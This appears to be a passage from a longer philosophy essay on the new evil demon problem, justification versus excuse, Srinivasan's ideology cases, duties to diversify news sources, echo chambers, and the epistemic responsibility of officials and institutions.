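Descartes imagined a demon that deceives a person about everything, and asked how we can know that we aren't its victims. In the 1980s, Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer put the demon to a different use, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains. Suppose that nobody is deceiving you. Now imagine a woman who has had the same experiences, memories and beliefs as you since birth, and who reasons exactly as you do. The only difference is that a demon produces all her experiences. The argument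 goes like this:

1. Her beliefs are as justified as yours.
2. The methods that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable method produced it.

The conclusion contradicts reliabilism. Most philosophers who have written about the case share the intuition behind step 1, so many reliabilists have tried to make room for it:

- Normal worlds: Goldman proposed in 1986 that a method has to be reliable in worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that eyesight is generally reliable, so the deceived woman may trust hers. But then clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight.
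- Two kinds of justification: Goldman later said that her beliefs are weakly justified, while ours can be strongly justified. BonJour objected that she seems *as* justified as we are, not justified in some other way.
- Good methods in bad surroundings: Sosa and Comesaña say that her methods would be reliable if she weren't in the demon's world, and that we sometimes call a belief justified for this reason. Goldman doubted that ordinary people judge beliefs relative to different surroundings.
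- The home environment: Majors and Sawyer require a method to be reliable in the environment that gave the person's thoughts their content. But a demon might start deceiving someone the day after her thirtieth birthday. On this view, its arrival would make no difference to whether her new beliefs were justified.
- People and beliefs: Bach and Engel say that the woman is justified in believing what she does, although her beliefs aren't justified. Kvanvig and Menzel reply that if she is justified in a belief, the belief is justified.

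The woman whose newspaper came under a dishonest owner is much like the person the demon starts deceiving at thirty. Sosa and Comesaña's answer seems to describe her best, because trusting a paper with a long record of accuracy is a good habit that the new owner has made unreliable. Luis, who misread the burglary figures, has no such defence, since his way of reading figures would mislead him anywhere. Goldman's "normal worlds" are harder to apply to politics, because people's general beliefs differ on whether the main broadcasters are honest.

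Being blameless is also a low standard. As Robert Audi points out, a man brainwashed into a belief may be blameless too, but the demon's victim has more in her favour because her experiences support her beliefs. A partisan who can point to things he has seen and heard is more like her than like the brainwashed man.

### Excuses

Other philosophers reject step 1 and say that the deceived woman is excused, not justified. Cohen thinks this misunderstands justification. He says it is a normative notion, and a believer shouldn't be "held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that permissibility is also normative, yet people sometimes do impermissible things because of facts they couldn't have known, and we excuse them.

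Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) gives the example of a driver who runs over someone's dog while backing carefully out of a drive. The driver may have an excuse for killing the dog, but wasn't justified in doing so. Littlejohn likewise thinks that how things look to a person matters for credit and blame, but that morality also deals with who needs protection from harm and who ought to apologize or make amends.

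Suppose Tomás's sources report that the manager of an immigrant hostel takes bribes, and he tells his neighbours. The report is made up. He isn't to blame for believing it, but once he finds out, he ought to correct it with his neighbours. He would have no such duty if he had never repeated the story. Calling his belief excused fits this well, because it allows that he wronged the manager without being at fault. But someone who calls his belief justified can also ask him to correct the story, so the example doesn't settle which description is right.

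### Srinivasan's cases

It seems harsh to say that the demon's victim has no justified beliefs about the world around her, but Srinivasan describes people for whom the same verdict seems right. One of them, Radha, lives in rural India with a husband who regularly beats her and says it is her fault for not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends agree, and nobody she knows has ever said otherwise. After careful thought, she believes that she deserves the beatings. Srinivasan thinks this belief is surely not justified, though Radha has an obvious excuse for it.

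Yet Radha seems to be in the same position as a brain in a vat that believes it has hands because someone is feeding it the experiences of an ordinary life. Both follow their evidence and are wrong through no fault of their own. Many philosophers would call the brain's belief justified.

Srinivasan pairs two more of her cases with older ones in the same way. In one, Nour correctly senses that her host is racist but can't say how she knows. In the other, Charles, who comes from a working-class family, is a new fellow of an Oxford college. His colleagues nickname him "Chavvy Charles" and are surprised that he is well-spoken. The head of the college, whose judgment he trusts, assures him that this is harmless fun and that he is oversensitive. Charles still believes, correctly, that he has experienced class prejudice.

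| Srinivasan's case | Her verdict | Older case | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nour is right about her host but can't give a reason | Justified | Norman, the clairvoyant, is right about where the president is but can't give a reason | Not justified |
| Charles is right about his college but dismisses a trusted person's denial | Justified | Mary is right that a sculpture is red but ignores a gallery assistant who says a hidden red light makes it look red | Not justified |
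| Radha is wrong but has followed all her evidence | Not justified | The brain in a vat is wrong but has followed all its evidence | Justified |

Internalists often use the older cases against externalists, who think justification also depends on facts outside the believer's point of view. Srinivasan's cases seem to favour externalism, so an internalist has to explain how they differ from the older ones.

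Her own explanation is that her characters live under "bad ideology", meaning widespread false beliefs that support a system of oppression and are sustained by it. She suggests that when we think about such people, we care less about whether they did their best and more about whether the system has cut them off from the truth. She grants that this explains our reactions but doesn't prove them right.

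An internalist could answer that Radha hasn't reflected well enough, because any competent adult can work out that nobody deserves to be beaten, whereas the brain could never work out by thinking that it has no hands. Srinivasan finds this implausible. She compares Radha to a man who works through a hard mathematical problem several times in his head and always gets the same wrong answer. His teacher and classmates tell him it is right. He would have solved the problem with pen and paper, but he has none. She strongly suspects that internalists would call his belief justified.

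Perhaps readers just sympathize with the victims of sexism, racism and class prejudice. To test this, Srinivasan, who is on the left and thinks abortion is permissible, imagines that it really is wrong. A young man has grown up among people who all defend it and blame his doubts on a hatred of women. He is sensitive to the moral truth, and she thinks his belief that abortion is wrong would be justified, though she dislikes saying so. This is a fair test of the verdicts on Nour and Charles. To test the verdict on Radha in a similar way, we would consider the young man's friends, who have listened to everyone they trust and thought hard, but are wrong in this story. If Radha's belief isn't justified, theirs presumably isn't either, and readers on the left may find that harder to accept.

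We also consider the two cases from different points of view. The demon's victim is a copy of the reader, so we imagine her situation from the inside, whereas we see Radha from the outside, already knowing that she is wrong and how the mistake harms her. Partisans are likely to do the same with politics. They may see their own side's mistakes as honest errors anyone would have made, and the other side's as the effects of a bad ideology.

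In *Radical internalism*, Johnson King (2022) agrees with Srinivasan that ideology distorts people's evidence, but denies that this is a reason to prefer externalism. Pettigrew (2021) also defends internalists against her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with the usual verdicts on the older cases in one sense of "justified", but can also understand the word in a sense that makes every true belief justified. If the word is that flexible, the verdicts on the two sets of cases may not contradict each other. The brain's belief can be justified in one sense and Radha's unjustified in another, which is close to what Lynch says about "rational".

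### A sincere believer in a false narrative

In a footnote, Srinivasan mentions a coal miner who wrongly blames immigrants for his unemployment, and a Wall Street trader who thinks he deserves his wealth because he works hard. She thinks neither belief is justified. She is inclined to excuse the miner more than the trader, but says this depends on what evidence each has.

Suppose new machines replaced the miner's crew, but his foreman, his workmates and the local radio all told him that the company had hired cheaper immigrants. A miner in another town heard the same story from the same kinds of people, and in his case it was true. Someone convinced by the demon case will say that the two men's beliefs are equally justified, while someone convinced by Radha's case will say that the first man's belief is unjustified but excused. Both sides can agree that the first man followed his evidence,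 that his sources misled him, and that he doesn't know why he lost his job.

The choice between "justified" and "excused" does affect the question about Ceuta. Srinivasan, like Littlejohn, thinks that only true beliefs can be justified, so on her view Almagro and his relatives could both be excused but not both justified.

The miner's excuse is less secure than that of the demon's victim, because he may be able to find out the truth:

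| What the miner did | Justified from his own point of view? | Reliable method? | At fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asked everyone he could, and they all blamed immigrants | Yes | No | No |
| He left the company's letter about the machines unopened because he feared what it said | Doubtful | No | To some degree |
| He read the letter, accepted it and went on blaming immigrants | No | No | Yes |

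Similarly, Srinivasan doesn't think all victims of oppression are like Radha, because some may be to blame for false beliefs that go against their own evidence.

### Duties to look for evidence

The miner who left the letter unopened may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the evidence he had. If he did something wrong, it was in how he gathered that evidence. Some philosophers think that only beliefs can be epistemically good or bad, so that choosing what to read is purely a practical matter. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip argues against this view with a case adapted from Roger White.

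Suppose everyone you ask at a party of economics professors says that interest rates will rise. Then you learn that someone at the door asked every professor the same question and had those who didn't expect a rise shot in another room. If 40 professors came and only 10 expected a rise, the 10 you can talk to will all agree, although three quarters of the original guests did not expect one. Once you know about the filtering, you should largely discount their agreement. If you have no way of knowing, you can't be criticized for trusting it. But suppose *you* did the filtering, by talking only to people who seemed likely to agree with you, and never noticed. Worsnip thinks you have then made an epistemic mistake, even if you responded correctly to everything you heard.

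Worsnip concludes that people ought to get news from outlets whose political views differ from their own. The duty is partly moral, because people use their beliefs when they vote, and it is reckless to base an important political decision on very selective evidence.

Worsnip objects to the simpler advice to choose unbiased news. If "unbiased" means giving every view equal treatment, unbiased news can mislead, as when reporters balance climate science with weakly supported objections. If it means accurate, everyone will think that the outlets they agree with are the unbiased ones. If it means influenced only by the evidence, readers can rarely tell whether the reporting qualifies. Worsnip also rejects Rini's defence of trusting our own side, because people who share our values may be good judges of which facts matter without being good judges of which claims are true.

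Even honest outlets can leave out stories that don't suit them. Worsnip says that left-leaning British media emphasised the pound's fall after the Brexit vote but mostly put its later recovery in the business pages. Suppose two outlets each publish 120 stories about immigration in a year, all of them true. In one, 90 stories are favourable to immigration and 30 are unfavourable, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Someone who reads only the first will find 75 percent of the news favourable. If she instead reads 60 typical stories from each, half will be favourable, and she will have spent no more time reading.

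The true balance may not be half and half, and the advice can backfire if one outlet is dishonest. If the second outlet invents a third of its stories, she will read about 20 false ones. Worsnip therefore exempts outlets that a person is justified in considering factually unreliable, though he suspects that people overestimate how many such outlets the other side has. The outlets must also be independent of each other, unlike Tomás's five sources.

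### Inside an echo chamber

Telling people to read more widely assumes that they will take what they read seriously. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two kinds of groups that hear mostly from their own side. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, often by accident. Someone who gets the news from friends on Facebook may never see a good argument against their shared politics, but has no particular reason to dismiss one. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders and to trust one another greatly. To belong, a person has to share certain core beliefs, including some that support this difference in trust.

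Nguyen draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. They describe how Limbaugh attacked the "mainstream media", gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own, and explained away opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem untrustworthy.

Hearing the other side can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose Lucía has a credence of 0.6 that a radio host is honest. He warns her that the other stations will accuse her party's leader of corruption this week. She thinks this has a probability of 0.95 if he is honest and 0.5 if he isn't. When the accusations come, her credence in his honesty should rise:

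(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.57 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.74

If she also thinks the stations would make the accusations whether or not they were true, she learns nothing about the leader. She has followed Bayes' rule and now trusts the host more.

An honest person could give the same kind of warning. A doctor might tell patients that a tobacco company will dispute her research, and they would be right to trust her more when it does. This supports the claim in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* that echo chambers are not a problem in themselves. On this view, Donald Trump's watching only Fox News and similar sources is a problem because they are unreliable, not because he relies on so few. That seems right about the warnings, but if a closed group's trusted sources become unreliable, its members will have difficulty finding out.

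Nguyen doesn't think members of echo chambers are simply gullible, and he thinks some aren't fully responsible for their beliefs. Everyone has to trust other people for most of what they know, and some people grow up in an echo chamber. They can follow good practices, such as checking a surprising claim with those they trust most, and still end up further from the truth. Leaving may require them to reconsider nearly everything they have learned and the people they learned it from, which may be more than we can reasonably expect of them.

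Worsnip's advice won't help such a person much, because she will think every outside source falls under his exemption. Telling her to think harder may not help either. Srinivasan says people in Radha's position would need the company of others who see things differently, not just more reflection.

It is still reasonable to expect smaller steps from Lucía. She may have a sister or an old colleague outside the group whom she trusts for other reasons, and she can ask them what they think. She can look for herself when the host says a hospital in her town has closed. She can also be more careful when a false belief would hurt somebody else, for example by not reporting a neighbour to the police without evidence of her own, even if she privately believes he is a criminal. An adult who joined an echo chamber for entertainment has less of an excuse than someone who grew up in one.

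Nothing in Almagro's account suggests that his relatives were in an echo chamber. They may have been in a bubble, but he may also have been in one in Granada.

### Officials and institutions

Lynch and Almagro largely agree about blame. Lynch accepts that the faults of ordinary believers usually aren't the main issue, since we all reason worse than we like to think, but he adds that blame depends on who the person is. His example is the US health secretary, whom he describes as anti-vaccine and anti-science. Because this man is in charge of the health care of hundreds of millions of people, Lynch thinks we should blame him, both morally and epistemically, for "shoddy or nonexistent epistemic practices". In his reply, Almagro fully agrees. He says it may be wrong to blame ordinary people caught up in bad surroundings, but officials with institutional power are responsible when they rely on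 irresponsible practices, promote them or build them into institutions. He adds that people with greater social power in general deserve special attention.

Neither of them explains in detail why power makes this difference, but there are good reasons to think it does. A parent who hears a rumour that a vaccine is dangerous has to find medical studies or decide whose summary to believe, while a health minister can ask a department of specialists. The parent's mistake may leave one child unprotected, but the minister's could affect every child in the country. A minister might sincerely distrust those specialists after years in an echo chamber. That could partly excuse believing the rumour, but it is a poor excuse for basing policy on it.

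Lynch, though, is usually less concerned with whether a particular person uses reliable methods than with whether a society protects and promotes reliable practices in the law, schools, museums, scientific institutions and universities. He says that the present US government is undermining or abandoning these practices in all of these, and that this is the best way to deepen the divide between ordinary Americans, because every piece of information then becomes a weapon against the other side. His short comment doesn't document the charge for each institution. The general claim is still plausible, since people who distrust each other can settle some disputes if they both trust a court or a statistics office.

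Levy reaches a similar conclusion from his view that most people respond rationally to the evidence they get. If bad beliefs come mainly from bad surroundings, the surroundings need repair. He expects little from teaching critical thinking, but thinks people can change their minds almost at once if they come to trust more reliable sources. He admits that trust is hard to restore, especially when some people are working to keep it low. Scientists whom the public distrusts may also come to feel contempt for the public, which would make trust harder to restore.

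Institutions can also save readers work. If 1,000 readers each spent two hours checking a story about crime, that would take 2,000 hours, and many would still get it wrong. A trained person with access to the police records might check it in three hours. It is therefore unreasonable to expect every citizen to check everything, provided that somebody competent is checking and the public can tell who it is.

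Citizens keep some responsibility for institutions because they vote for the people who run them. A voter who could never check the crime figures may still know that a candidate plans to close the office that publishes them. But if everyone he trusts has told him that the office falsifies the figures, he may vote for the candidate, sincerely believing that he is protecting the truth.
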